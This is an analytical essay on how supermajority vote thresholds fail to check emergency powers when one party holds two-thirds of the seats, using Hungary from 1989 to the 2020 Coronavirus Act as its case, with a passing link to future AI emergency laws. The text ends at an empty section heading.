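# Two-Thirds Majorities Held by One Party: Hungary's 2020 Coronavirus Act and Vote Thresholds for AI Emergency Powers

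## What a vote threshold is meant to do in an emergency

Emergency powers let a government do things that ordinary law forbids, but only in a crisis such as a war, an epidemic or a flood. Many constitutions require the legislature's approval before a government can use these powers for long. Some require a supermajority, a share of the votes above one half, such as 60% or two-thirds. This is meant to make the government persuade some of its opponents, since no party is expected to have that many votes of its own. In Hungary one electoral alliance did have enough votes, and it repeatedly authorised its own government to rule by decree from March 2020, when parliament passed the Coronavirus Act, until May 2026. The case matters for any emergency law whose main safeguard is a large majority, including laws that would give a government emergency powers over artificial intelligence.

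### How a legislature checks an emergency

The argument for emergency powers goes back at least to the 1780s, when Alexander Hamilton, defending the draft American constitution, wrote that "the circumstances that endanger the safety of nations are infinite". He concluded that no constitution could wisely limit the power that guards against them. *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions* (Horváth, 2025) opens its comparison of forty constitutions with that passage. Most constitution-writers since Hamilton have accepted his premise but still attach conditions to the powers they grant. International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, a guide from an intergovernmental body that advises on constitutions, lists the purposes of these powers as protecting lives and property, keeping essential services working, and sending relief where people need it most. To do this, the government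 may be allowed to suspend some rights, set aside some of the checks on it and even delay elections.

About 90% of the world's constitutions contain emergency clauses, according to Bjørnskov and Voigt's *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, and at least 125 governments declared one over COVID-19.

An emergency usually starts with a declaration, most often by the head of state and sometimes by the cabinet. The government can then act at once, but only for a short time on its own authority. Authorisation is the legislature's vote to let the emergency, or the decrees issued under it, continue beyond that first period. It may carry a sunset, a date on which the power lapses unless the legislature renews it. Termination is the deliberate ending of an emergency before any such date. Many constitutions omit some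 of these steps. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that in 2017 only 56% of those with emergency clauses required anyone other than the declarer to approve the declaration. Only 35.9% of constitutions set a fixed period and made any extension depend on the legislature, up from a little under 19% in 1979.

A high vote threshold restrains a government in an emergency only if the government is the side that has to reach it. Which side that is depends on what happens when the legislature does nothing. With a sunset clause, the emergency ends unless the government finds the votes to extend it, whereas without one it continues until opponents find the votes to end it. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) gives two examples of the second arrangement. It describes Germany's constitution as requiring two-thirds of the lower house to agree before the country enters a "state of defence", which then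 lasts until a majority in both houses votes to end it. In the United States, a president can declare a national emergency alone. Since 1985, Congress has been able to end one only by a resolution that the president may veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds, so the supermajority requirement protects the emergency.

### Why a simple majority may not be enough

An emergency with a sunset clause can still last indefinitely if a simple majority can keep renewing it. Israel has been under an official state of emergency since its creation. By law no emergency there may last more than a year, but the Knesset, Israel's parliament, can renew it by simple majority as often as it likes, as Ackerman notes. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* says these yearly renewals have become routine.

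This is roughly what one should expect in a parliamentary system. The government is in office because most of the chamber supports it, and the same members then vote on its emergency. The vote has some value because ministers must explain themselves in public, but the result is not in doubt. A higher threshold is meant to make the government get agreement from the opposition too. Drafters could get the same effect by requiring the consent of at least one opposition party. They mostly write a number instead, presumably because they then don't have to define an opposition and anyone can check whether the number was reached. Ackerman points out that if the law requires 80 votes out of 100 and the government gets 75, a judge can say the emergency is over without elaborate reasoning.

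The number is therefore a stand-in for a deal between rivals, and one can work out how much of a deal it requires. Let N be the number of seats in the chamber, q the required share and g the seats of the governing party, including any partners in a fixed electoral alliance. The outside votes, meaning the votes the government must win from other parties, are

**outside votes = the larger of 0 and (qN, rounded up, − g)**

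In a chamber of 199 seats, the size of Hungary's parliament, a two-thirds rule requires 133 votes. A government with 110 seats needs 23 more votes from the 89 opposition members, a little over a quarter of them. Those members can ask for something in exchange, such as a shorter period or a narrower list of powers. If the governing party wins 133 seats at the next election, it no longer needs outside votes and the government can authorise itself, even though neither the constitution nor the threshold has changed. A party in that position is a dominant party with respect to the two-thirds threshold, though it might still fall short of four-fifths.

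The formula counts seats but doesn't account for loyalties. If a government needs five outside votes and a small friendly party has six, the check is weaker than the formula suggests. The check can also be stronger than the formula suggests if the governing party's own members rebel, although in a disciplined party a government can usually count on g.

### Two-thirds of the members, or of those in the room

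The two-thirds threshold discussed so far is based on all 199 members of the chamber, present or not. Many rules instead require two-thirds of the members present. The two thresholds are the same when everyone attends, but the second requires fewer votes when members are absent. Opposition parties can cause such absences by walking out, a familiar form of protest.

Here is the 110-seat government again, under a rule that counts only those present. All its own members attend and vote yes.

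| Opposition members absent | Members present | Votes needed | Outside votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 199 | 133 | 23 |
| 33 | 166 | 111 | 1 |
| 34 | 165 | 110 | 0 |
| 89 (full boycott) | 110 | 74 | 0 |

Once 34 of the 89 opposition members leave, the government can pass the measure alone. A quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote, does little to prevent this. If the quorum is half the chamber, or 100 members, the government can meet it with its own members. With only 100 members present, 67 votes, about a third of the whole chamber, would be enough to pass the measure.

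Under a rule of two-thirds of all members, the government needs 133 votes whatever the opposition does. An absent member has the same effect as one who votes against, so the opposition loses nothing by boycotting the vote. The government's own absences also matter more. A party with exactly 133 seats loses the vote if one of its members is ill. If only members present were counted, it could still win with one member absent (132 votes out of 198) but not with two, because 131 out of 197 is just under two-thirds.

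Counting only the members present can also make an emergency easier to end. In Poland the president can declare an emergency for up to ninety days without prior approval, but the Sejm, the lower house, can annul it by an absolute majority with at least half of its members present. If only half attend, the votes of slightly more than a quarter of all members are enough.

### Ackerman's escalating threshold

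A two-thirds threshold is fixed, so a government that meets it once faces the same threshold next time. Ackerman, a professor at Yale, proposed a threshold that rises from one vote to the next. Writing in early 2004 with the attacks of September 11 in mind, he argued that terrorism causes panic, which politicians can use to make lasting cuts in liberty, but does not threaten to replace the government of a mature democracy. He was willing to let the government detain suspects for a time without the usual evidence, but he wanted the emergency to be hard to prolong.

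The government acts alone for a week at most if the legislature is sitting, and for two weeks if it is not. The emergency then lapses unless a simple majority approves it, and that approval lasts two or three months. Continuing takes 60% for the next two months, 70% for the two after that, and 80% for every extension thereafter. He called this a "supermajoritarian escalator"; the general term is an escalating threshold. In a chamber of 100, with a government that holds 55 seats, it works out like this:

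| Stage | Votes needed | Outside votes | Votes that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | 51 | 0 | 50 |
| First renewal | 60 | 5 | 41 |
| Second renewal | 70 | 15 | 31 |
| Every later renewal | 80 | 25 | 21 |

Only an actual attack can start the emergency, because security services always have a report of some looming danger that a prime minister could cite. After an emergency lapses, the threshold for declaring a new one falls as gradually as it rose, from 80% to 70% after two months and so on. Otherwise a government could let an emergency expire and declare another the next day with a simple majority.

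Ackerman had other reasons for requiring a supermajority besides making renewal difficult. Frequent votes make legislators and the press ask again whether the emergency is necessary, but he thought people would grow used to the emergency if a bare majority kept renewing it. He also argued that the wrong done to a detainee grows with time, so a sixth month in custody needs more justification than the first week. His other concern was electoral abuse. A majority party can campaign as the nation's protector during an emergency, but that claim is harder to make if the emergency continues only because the opposition also votes for it.

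Raising the threshold over time also affects how people act before the later votes. An executive that will need opposition support in two months has reason to use its powers gently now. Prosecutors who expect the emergency to end will prepare proper cases against detainees, or release those against whom they have none. Cautious legislators can vote yes right after an attack, when the measure would pass anyway, and later oppose another extension by saying that they have already supported the government twice.

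The obvious objection is that 21% of a legislature could end an emergency that most citizens still want, perhaps wrongly. Ackerman accepts that the return to normal will frighten many people whenever it comes. He is flexible about the numbers, and would accept longer periods, a threshold that rises more slowly, or a final threshold below 80%. In a shorter version for The American Prospect he wrote that he had "no stake in these particular details". But he defends the principle of an escalating threshold against Poland's stricter rule, which allows a single extension of sixty days, after which the emergency must end whatever the circumstances. Ackerman thought that this rule invites officials to break the law if the danger is still real, whereas an escalating threshold lets an overwhelming majority extend the emergency.

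A harder problem is that the threshold itself can be changed. Ackerman doubted that his scheme could pass as an amendment to the US Constitution, so for the United States he proposed an ordinary statute, which a later Congress could repeal by simple majority. He considered what would happen if a renewal got only 75 votes out of 100, short of the required 80%, and the majority then moved to abolish the requirement. He hoped that members who would happily vote for another two months would hesitate to destroy the framework, and that courts would treat its destruction as a warning. The legal remedy is entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law, but the entrenchment has to protect the entrenching clause too. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* gives an Israeli example. Since 2018 it has taken 80 of the Knesset's 120 members to alter a clause on the status of Jerusalem,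 but only 61 to amend the section that contains the 80-vote requirement. On that wording, 61 members could apparently lower the requirement and then alter the clause.

Ackerman's argument relies on modern societies being too divided to sustain 80% support for long. For the United States, he relied on individual dissenters. The American Civil Liberties Union had scored members of the House of Representatives on fifteen votes, and 115 of the 435 sided with it on 80% of them, more than the 88 needed to block a renewal at the last step. He knew that European deputies have much less freedom to defy their leaders, but wrote in a footnote that proportional representation usually makes up for this by producing more parties, whose leaders would make the decision. That is true of many European parliaments, but it provides no check in a country where deputies are disciplined and one party is very large.

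Ackerman admired South Africa's constitution as the first to contain an escalating threshold, but he warned that a dominant party there might prolong an emergency almost indefinitely on party-line votes. A simple majority can approve an emergency and extend it once, for up to three months, and every further extension needs 60% of all members of the National Assembly. That is 240 votes out of 400, and the African National Congress had won 266 seats at the previous election, so it needed no votes from other parties. Ackerman proposed adding more steps. On those seat numbers this would have worked, since a 70% vote would have required 14 votes from other parties and an 80% vote would have required 54. Adding steps works only while the top threshold is above the governing party's share of the seats. He voiced no similar worry about Hungary, which his essay describes as one of the stricter countries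 because its constitution at the time required a two-thirds vote before an emergency could take effect.

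## Hungary's two-thirds rules before the pandemic, 1989 to 2019

The two-thirds vote that Ackerman noticed was one of many in Hungary's constitution. Most dated from 1989 and 1990, when the country was leaving one-party rule and the negotiators wanted future governments to share the most important decisions with their opponents.

### Rules written for several parties

In 1989 the ruling communist party and an alliance of opposition groups held the National Roundtable Talks, where they planned how to turn the 1949 Stalinist constitution into a democratic one. The old parliament enacted the result that October. According to Eurozine's *The decline of liberal democracy in Europe's midst*, the new text followed a consensual model of democracy, designed for a parliament of more than two parties and a coalition government. Under its preamble, which the University of Minnesota's *Constitution of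 Hungary* gives in English, the text would apply only until the country adopted a new constitution.

*Hungary's Constitutional Transformation* (Kovács and Tóth, 2011) describes which decisions required a two-thirds vote in parliament. Amending the constitution required two-thirds of all members, which was 258 of 386 at the time, but no referendum or second vote by a later parliament. Laws on sensitive subjects, such as free speech, the right of assembly and the electoral system, required two-thirds of the members present. Parliament also needed a two-thirds vote to elect the chief justice of the Supreme Court, the ombudsmen and the judges of the Constitutional Court, which reviews whether laws are constitutional.

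The two-thirds rules were partly a matter of principle and partly a bargain between the first elected government and the opposition. A simple majority could govern, but it could not rebuild the state or restrict fundamental rights. The rules mattered a lot because Hungary had few other checks on the government. It has a single parliamentary chamber and no federal states, and its president has only a limited veto. The Constitutional Court was powerful, and anyone could ask it to review a law without showing that the law affected them. But parliament chose the court's judges by a two-thirds vote and could rewrite the constitution they applied by the same majority. Kovács and Tóth call the balance fragile because a government with two-thirds of the seats could do all of this alone.

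### The four-fifths rule of the 1990s

The first government with two-thirds of the seats took office in 1994. It was a coalition of the Hungarian Socialist Party, which had grown out of the old communist party, and the liberal Alliance of Free Democrats, with about 72% of the seats between them. Kovács and Tóth report that the coalition passed some two-thirds laws without seeking the opposition's consent. It was more careful about the new constitution that the 1989 preamble had promised.

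The coalition added a clause, Article 24(5), that required four-fifths of all members of parliament to approve the detailed rules for preparing a new constitution. Four-fifths of 386 is 309, so the government had to find about thirty votes from other parties. The clause covered only the procedure, so the finished constitution would still need just two-thirds. But the opposition could refuse to begin until it had a procedure it trusted.

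*Orbán's (Counter-)Revolution of the Voting Booth and How it was Made Possible* (Arato, 2011) is an insider's account of how this came about. Andrew Arato, a political theorist at the New School in New York, supported the Free Democrats' entry into the coalition and took part in the constitutional work. The minority parties, including Viktor Orbán's Fidesz, which would later hold a two-thirds majority itself, feared a "constitutional dictatorship" of the two governing parties. Arato and others pressed the coalition, through the Free Democrats, to reassure them. Besides the four-fifths clause, the opposition got equal representation for every party on the drafting committee and a voting rule that required broad agreement. By Arato's account, Fidesz was pleased with these terms and became one of the most active participants.

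The effort still failed. Arato blames the Socialist prime minister, Gyula Horn, for turning against a draft his own party had helped negotiate. Kovács and Tóth point to the hostility between the parties and how far apart their ideas were, and say the talks finally collapsed in 1997. The 1989 constitution stayed in force with occasional amendments, and Article 24(5) remained in force with it.

### How a two-thirds vote removed the four-fifths rule

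In April 2010 Fidesz and its small partner, the Christian Democratic People's Party, won 263 of the 386 seats on a joint list, five more than the 258 needed to amend the constitution. Orbán soon announced that there would be a new constitution. Under Article 24(5) his side would have needed 309 votes to set the rules for preparing it, 46 more than it had. On 5 July 2010 parliament repealed Article 24(5) by an ordinary constitutional amendment, which the governing parties had enough votes to pass on their own.

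In *Arato on Constitution Making in Hungary and the 4/5 Rule* (2011), Arato argued that the repeal was unlawful. If a two-thirds majority could delete the clause, parliament could always avoid the requirement to agree the rules by four-fifths. Nobody would write such a rule on purpose, he reasoned, so the clause should be read as protecting itself. He compared it with the clause in Germany's Basic Law that puts certain principles beyond amendment, and with the US Constitution's guarantee of equal Senate representation. Neither expressly protects itself, but lawyers read both as if they did.

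The other side could point out that Article 24(5) did not mention its own amendment, while Article 24(3) gave a general power to amend the constitution by two-thirds. Arato also concedes that the parliament of the 1990s had meant the clause to expire. Because of a drafting error, the sunset provision appeared only in accompanying legislation, not in the constitution. He replies that Fidesz would not have bothered to repeal a clause that had already lapsed. He seems right that the clause was still in force, but that doesn't settle how many votes were needed to remove it.

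No court decided the question. The Constitutional Court had earlier held that it could not review constitutional amendments, because an amendment becomes part of the constitution that judges would have to test it against. Arato thought this reasoning did not apply to a complaint about procedure, but nobody brought one.

The practical lesson holds whichever side had the better legal argument. When it takes fewer votes to repeal a rule than to comply with it, the lower number is the one that counts:

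**effective threshold = the lower of the rule's own threshold and the threshold for repealing it**

In 2010, the Fidesz alliance needed 46 outside votes to comply with Article 24(5) but none to repeal it. A vote threshold cannot bind a majority large enough to repeal it. In the 1990s, the Socialists and Free Democrats also had enough seats to repeal their own clause. They chose to follow it, but their choice did not bind the next party to win two-thirds. Israel's clause on the status of Jerusalem has the same defect.

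In the same weeks, parliament changed how constitutional judges were nominated. Previously each party group had one member on the nominating committee, so a candidate needed some agreement between parties even before the two-thirds vote. The new rule filled the committee in proportion to seats in parliament, which let the majority nominate alone. The president at first sent the legislation back. According to Országgyűlés' *Jegyzőkönyv* (2010), the minutes of parliament's constitutional committee, a Socialist member then proposed that parliament, the president and the national judicial council take turns nominating judges. Under the resulting rule, Kovács and Tóth write, the majority no longer had to work with the opposition at all, and it soon nominated and elected two new judges.

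### From half the votes to two-thirds of the seats

Fidesz and its partner won their 263 seats with 52.73% of the vote, Harangozó (2010) reported in *Fidesz secures two-thirds victory* the day after the second round. The electoral system predated their majority. Voters cast one vote for a candidate in their district and one for a party list. Each of the 176 districts elected one member, and the remaining seats came from county lists and a national compensation list. If no candidate won more than half the votes in a district, it held a second round. A party with a wide national lead could win nearly all the districts, and the lists only partly corrected for this. Kovács and Tóth calculate that a little over half of the votes could bring two-thirds of the seats.

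Arato had warned since the early 1990s about combining a two-thirds rule with an electoral system that gives the largest party a big bonus in seats. A two-thirds rule is hard to meet if seats roughly follow votes, but much easier with such a bonus. Hungary's electoral law was a statute separate from the constitution, and changing it took two-thirds of the members present. A party that had gained two-thirds of the seats through that law could therefore rewrite it alone.

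The Fidesz majority did rewrite it, and cut parliament to 199 seats. From 2014 onwards the system worked as follows.

1. The country has 106 districts. The candidate with the most votes wins the seat, even with far less than half, and there is no second round.
2. The votes cast for losing candidates go to their parties' national lists, on top of the votes that the lists receive directly. This compensates parties that win votes but few districts.
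3. The winner's party also receives votes for its list, equal to the winner's lead over the runner-up minus one. This is winner compensation, which the earlier system did not have.
4. The remaining 93 seats go to the national lists roughly in proportion to these combined totals. A party needs at least 5% of the list vote to take part, and joint lists need more.

Suppose party A gets 22,000 votes in a district, party B 18,000 and party C 10,000. A wins the seat with 44%. B's list then receives 18,000 extra votes, C's 10,000 and A's 3,999. Without winner compensation, A's list would receive none from this district, since A's voters already have their member. Under the old two-round system, A might also have lost the seat, because C's voters could have moved to B in the second round.

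The table gives the results for the Fidesz alliance. The vote share is its share of the party-list vote.

| Election | Vote share | Districts won | Total seats | Seat share | Seat share ÷ vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 52.7% | 173 of 176 | 263 of 386 | 68.1% | 1.29 |
| 2014 | 44.9% | 96 of 106 | 133 of 199 | 66.8% | 1.49 |
| 2018 | 49.3% | 91 of 106 | 133 of 199 | 66.8% | 1.36 |
| 2022 | 54.1% | 87 of 106 | 135 of 199 | 67.8% | 1.25 |

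In 2014 the alliance won two-thirds of the seats with fewer than half of the votes. Most of the gain came from the districts, where its opponents were split between the left and the radical-right party Jobbik and no longer had a second round in which to combine. But the alliance won 133 of the 199 seats in both 2014 and 2018, the minimum for a two-thirds majority. If winner compensation gave it even one of those seats in either year, it would have needed an outside vote to reach two-thirds without that rule.

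Hungarian Review's *May There Be Peace, Freedom and Accord* defends the new electoral system as a transparent framework, adopted by the normal parliamentary rules and open to every party. It argues that the concerns were political rather than legal, because post-communist Hungary had not seen a stable and unified supermajority before. The 2010 result does show that the old rules could also give the winner a large bonus, and the new rules favoured whichever party came first, including in 2026, when Fidesz came second. But the two-thirds rule was meant to make parties negotiate, and an electoral system that regularly gives one party two-thirds of the seats defeats that purpose, whichever party benefits.

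### The Fundamental Law and cardinal acts

The new majority amended the old constitution ten times within half a year and then replaced it. A parliamentary committee with members from every party began preparing the new constitution, but the opposition left when the majority moved to restrict the Constitutional Court's powers. Three politicians from the governing side then drafted the text. The government sent every citizen a twelve-question survey and was still processing about 900,000 replies when the draft reached parliament in March 2011.

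Parliament adopted the Fundamental Law on 18 April 2011 by 262 votes to 44, and it took effect on 1 January 2012. Fidesz and the Christian Democrats voted for it, Jobbik voted against it, and the Socialists and the green party Politics Can Be Different boycotted the vote. The boycott did not change the result, because 262 votes was four more than required. According to *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary* (2018), the enactment followed the old constitution's procedure except for a special provision of the house rules, although the content amounted to a revolution.

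The Fundamental Law kept the old amendment rule of two-thirds of all members. Arato writes that Fidesz had earlier considered requiring two successive parliaments to approve an amendment, each by two-thirds, which he thought the best idea in the whole plan. Fidesz dropped the idea after the Socialists suggested applying it first to Fidesz's own constitution. The rule would have required an election before any majority could finish amending the constitution, however many seats it held.

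Under the easier rule, the government could change the constitution as needed. In March 2013 parliament passed the fourteen-page Fourth Amendment by 265 votes to 11. The other 109 members abstained or stayed away, and nobody in the governing parties voted against it. Diritti Comparati's *A Flexible Constitution* concludes that when a disciplined government holds a two-thirds majority, the line between making a constitution and passing a law blurs.

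Cardinal acts rank below the constitution, and parliament can pass or amend them only with the votes of two-thirds of the members present. They continued the two-thirds laws of 1989 under a new name. According to Beáta Bakó's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the original laws covered matters such as the courts, elections and citizenship, on which the founders wanted a compromise. Fidesz added migration, pensions and some taxes, and brought the number of cardinal acts above thirty. Bakó thinks Fidesz wanted to fix its own policies in place, assuming that a later government would have only a simple majority.

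A two-thirds rule does not restrict a government that holds two-thirds of the seats, and it can protect that government's laws after it loses power. A government with 133 seats can pass a cardinal act without votes from other parties. If every member attends, a successor with 105 seats needs 28 votes from other parties to change that act, and the party that wrote it can refuse to provide them.

Two-thirds rules also governed appointments. Under the Fundamental Law, parliament elects fifteen constitutional judges, up from eleven, for twelve-year terms by a vote of two-thirds of all members. The chief prosecutor also needs a two-thirds vote and serves nine years. Until 2010 the post required only a simple majority and the term was six years. The government presented the change as strengthening the prosecutor's independence, but Kovács and Tóth point out that the existing prosecutor stays in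 office if a later parliament cannot reach two-thirds for a successor. A failed vote therefore keeps the dominant party's choice in place, much as an emergency with no sunset continues if a vote to end it fails.

### The emergency articles

Articles 48 to 54 of the Fundamental Law set out Hungary's emergency regimes, known collectively as the special legal order. The original text had five, and a 2016 amendment added a sixth, the state of terrorist threat. The *Observatory on emergency situations*, a survey by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, describes them as they stood in 2020.

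| Regime and cause | Who starts it | Vote required | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of national crisis: war or imminent danger of war | Parliament | Two-thirds of all members | No fixed end |
| State of emergency: armed attempt to overthrow the legal order or seize power, or mass armed violence | Parliament | Two-thirds of all members | President's decrees lapse after 30 days unless extended |
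| State of preventive defence: threat of external attack, or a duty to allies | Parliament | Two-thirds of members present | Fixed term, renewable; government may act for up to 60 days while awaiting the vote |
| State of terrorist threat: terrorist attack, or a significant and direct threat of one | Parliament | Two-thirds of members present | Fixed term, renewable; government may act for up to 15 days while awaiting the vote |
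| Unexpected attack: foreign armed groups enter the country | Government acts at once | None | Until parliament decides on a state of emergency or national crisis |
| State of danger: natural disaster or industrial accident | Government | None | No fixed end; decrees lapse after 15 days unless parliament authorises their extension |

Ackerman's description of Hungary as a strict country fits the first four rows. For war, revolt and terrorism, parliament had to reach two-thirds before the emergency could properly begin. The government could declare a state of danger without a vote, because the drafters had in mind floods and chemical spills, where people would die if the government waited for one. The Venice Commission notes that the declaration had had no expiry date since 1990. The government had a duty to end the state of danger once the conditions for it had passed, but it judged for itself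 whether they had.

In a state of danger, the government could by decree suspend statutes, depart from them and take other extraordinary measures, within limits set by a cardinal act. Under Article 53, each decree lapsed after fifteen days unless parliament authorised the government to extend it. The article named no special majority for this authorisation, so the default of more than half of the members present applied. The government needed a two-thirds majority only to change the cardinal act itself, for instance to widen the list of permitted measures. The article also set no limit on how long an authorisation could last, so a single vote in parliament could remove what the first section calls a sunset.

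Mészáros (2020), in *Carl Schmitt in Hungary*, notes that in a state of danger parliament continued to sit and legislate as usual while the government ruled by decree. The regimes for war and armed revolt, by contrast, transferred powers away from parliament, for example to a National Defence Council. Keeping parliament at work is safer in one way, since it can object at any time, but Mészáros worries that it also makes the emergency easier to get used to, because ordinary and exceptional government go on side by side.

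It was also uncertain whether an epidemic could justify a state of danger. The Fundamental Law mentioned only natural disasters and industrial accidents. The Disaster Management Act of 2011 added human epidemics under the heading of "other dangers". Mészáros argues that a statute cannot widen the grounds set by the constitution, so a state of danger for an epidemic had no constitutional basis. The Venice Commission's survey treats the Act as a more detailed description of the disasters the constitution already covers. A dominant party could have settled the matter by adding "epidemic" to Article 53, but nobody had done so by the end of 2019.

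### Two seats short, 2015 to 2018

The alliance lacked a two-thirds majority for about three years. It lost a by-election in Veszprém to an independent in February 2015 and another in Tapolca to Jobbik in April. These losses reduced it from 133 seats to 131, so it needed two outside votes to amend the constitution. Cardinal acts were slightly easier to pass because they required two-thirds of only the members present. If three opposition members stayed away, 131 votes out of 196 were enough.

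The period comes close to an experiment because the party, its leader and the constitution stayed the same while two of the 199 seats changed hands.

In September 2015, when large numbers of refugees were crossing Hungary, parliament bypassed the constitution's emergency system. It passed two acts that created an "emergency caused by mass immigration", a regime that did not exist in the Fundamental Law. Mészáros describes how these acts let the government declare the new emergency and apply special measures to asylum seekers without the guarantees in Articles 48 to 54. The government was still renewing the emergency almost five years later, when hardly any refugees were arriving. A high threshold for emergencies listed in a constitution gives little protection if a government can create a similar one by statute.

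Creating the state of terrorist threat required a constitutional amendment, and the government was a few votes short of two-thirds, so it needed opposition support. A draft that became public in January 2016 would have let the government declare this emergency itself. After talks with the other parties, the revised text gave that power to parliament, which could declare the emergency for a fixed term by a vote of two-thirds of the members present. The government could act alone for at most fifteen days while it waited for the vote. Jobbik supported this version, and parliament adopted it in June 2016. The government had accepted a weaker power to get the votes it lacked, which is what the designers of the two-thirds threshold wanted in 1989.

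But the opposition had won another two-thirds rule, which would restrain the government only while it held less than two-thirds of the seats. The next election was less than two years away. A rule that required votes from at least one opposition party would have restrained the government even if it won two-thirds in that election.

The second amendment failed. In October 2016 the government held a referendum against the European Union's plan to distribute asylum seekers among member states, but turnout was too low for the result to be valid. Orbán then proposed amending the Fundamental Law to ban the settlement of foreign populations. On 8 November 2016 the amendment received 131 votes in favour, two short of the 133 it needed, and 3 against. Most of the opposition did not vote. Jobbik agreed with the ban and had enough members to supply the missing votes, but it demanded that the government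 first end a scheme under which wealthy foreigners could obtain residence rights by investing in government bonds. The government did not do so in time.

Two amendments are a small sample, and in both cases the deciding party shared much of the government's outlook on migration and security. Even so, the result is hard to explain by anything except the seat count. Jobbik used its position to bargain over an unrelated policy, which the founders may not have intended, but it could do so only because the government needed its votes.

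In April 2018 the alliance again won 133 seats. That June parliament passed a constitutional amendment containing the ban on settling foreign populations, and this time the government did not need any other party's votes.

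## The Coronavirus Act of March 2020

When the coronavirus reached Hungary, Fidesz and its partner still held 133 of the 199 seats in parliament, enough for any two-thirds vote. They lost a vote on their emergency bill on 23 March 2020 because that vote required a four-fifths majority, but they passed the bill a week later.

### From the declaration to the bill

The government declared a state of danger on 11 March, by Decree 40/2020. Over the next two weeks it closed the borders to foreign citizens, shut cinemas and theatres, shortened shop hours and moved school teaching online. Emergency decrees had a fifteen-day limit, so the earliest would expire around 26 March.

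The Hungarian Government's *A koronavírus elleni védekezésről* (2020) ("On protection against the coronavirus") reached parliament late on Friday 20 March. The bill let the government extend all its emergency decrees, including ones it had not yet written, for as long as the state of danger lasted, though a short bill extending the existing decrees for a month or two would have met the deadline. The government's bill also widened its power to override statutes, suspended by-elections and referendums, and changed the criminal code.

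The main reason the bill's explanatory notes gave for leaving out an end date was that parliament might be unable to meet, either because it lacked a quorum or because a sitting would spread the virus. This was a reasonable worry in March 2020, but the open-ended authorisation applied whether or not parliament could meet. The drafters could have limited the automatic extension to periods when parliament could not meet. They could also have let members meet online, as section 5 of the same bill allowed the Constitutional Court to do. Romania's parliament had approved a 30-day emergency in an online vote, as the constitutional lawyer Renáta Uitz notes in *Hungary's Enabling Act*.

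### The four-fifths vote of 23 March

The government wanted the final vote on Tuesday 24 March, before the first decrees lapsed. Parliament needed a four-fifths majority to depart from its house rules and vote that soon. On Monday, 137 members voted to do so and 52 voted against, according to Portfolio's *Opposition parties block rushed vote on 'Lex Covid'* (2020). A four-fifths majority of those 189 members would have been 152, so the motion fell 15 votes short.

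According to XpatLoop's *Hungarian Opposition Votes Against Deviating From House Rules* (2020), the governing parties, national minority representatives and four members of the far-right party Mi Hazánk voted yes. Jobbik, the Socialists, the Democratic Coalition, Politics Can Be Different, Dialogue and four independents voted no.

Before the vote, Máté Kocsis, who led the Fidesz group, told the opposition that it could also help by leaving the chamber. His offer makes sense only if the required majority was a share of the members present. With 137 yes votes, the motion would have passed with up to 171 members in the room. The government would therefore have won without any more yes votes if 18 of the 52 opponents had walked out.

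Opposition parties wanted a time limit in return for their support. The Socialists proposed 90 days, and the Democratic Coalition wanted a review every 15 days. Dialogue would have accepted 90 days with further constitutional guarantees, the Budapest Business Journal reported.

Viktor Orbán refused any deadline. In *Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's statement in Parliament* (2020), he told the opposition that a successful defence would slow the virus and so prolong the epidemic, and that everyone would be worse off in ninety days than they were then. This is a reason to expect a renewal in June, which his majority could have passed quickly, but it doesn't explain why the government should never have to ask for one. He was franker about another motive, which was that he did not want members arguing over whether the government had been entitled to make its decisions after it had made them.

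Orbán also told the opposition that "we will be able to manage this crisis without you", and his alliance had enough votes to pass the bill alone. No part of the bill needed more than a two-thirds majority, and the alliance could use a slower fast-track procedure that also required two-thirds. The four-fifths rule was the only one that made the government depend on opposition votes, but it governed the timetable and gave the opposition about six days.

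### The decrees run out

During those days the first decrees reached their fifteen-day limit. On its front page of 25 March, Magyar Hírlap (2020) accused the opposition of abandoning the country and reported that Gergely Gulyás, the minister in charge of the Prime Minister's Office, expected the cabinet to look for a solution that day.

The authorities found a legal basis in ordinary health law. On 26 March the Chief Medical Officer issued an order that kept the entry ban, the university closures and a transit corridor for foreign travellers in place. Domokos Lázár, a legal researcher, writes in the Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *A state in danger* that the order replaced the expiring decrees and was based on the Healthcare Act of 1997. He takes this as proof that the government had never needed a special legal order for its measures.

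He seems to be right about borders and universities. But a medical officer could hardly have suspended loan repayments, as the government had done in mid-March, so ordinary health law was probably not enough for everything. Still, it covered enough that the opposition's refusal did not leave the country defenceless, contrary to what the government's supporters claimed.

### The vote of 30 March

Opposition members used the extra week to propose amendments. Lukács (2020), for Jobbik, proposed replacing "until the end of the state of danger" with a limit of sixty days and, in a second amendment, ninety. Two independents, Bencsik and Bana (2020), wanted to forbid restrictions of rights that were not closely connected with the epidemic. None of these changes entered the law, and the text that parliament adopted on Monday 30 March matches the bill of 20 March apart from tidier wording in section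 3.

News reports differ slightly on the vote count. The state news agency, as cited by the Budapest Business Journal, and Index's *Hungarian Coronavirus Act passes, granting Viktor Orbán unprecedented emergency powers* both give 137 votes to 53. Some other reports give 138 to 53. The figure of 137 has better support, but both may be correct, because parliament can vote separately on the parts of a bill that need two-thirds and the parts that don't. It did so on another bill that June, when the Budapest Business Journal recorded 135 votes to 54 on one part and 132 to 56 on the other.

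The alliance held 133 seats, so at least four of the 137 votes came from outside it. *Hungary approves extra government powers, with no end date* (2020), by Pablo Gorondi of the Associated Press, attributes the result to Fidesz and "other government supporters". The additional votes most likely came from the Mi Hazánk members and minority representatives who had supported the government a week earlier, when the total was also 137.

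The government did not need the outside votes. According to its cover page, the bill needed the support of two-thirds of the members present, which was 127 if only the 190 who voted were there. Gorondi reports that it required 133 votes, but that is two-thirds of all members. Against 53 no votes, 106 yes votes would have been enough, so the alliance could have passed the bill alone even with 27 of its own members absent.

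The same day, President János Áder signed the Act and the official gazette published it as *2020. évi XII. törvény a koronavírus elleni védekezésről* (2020). It took effect on 31 March.

### What the Act contained

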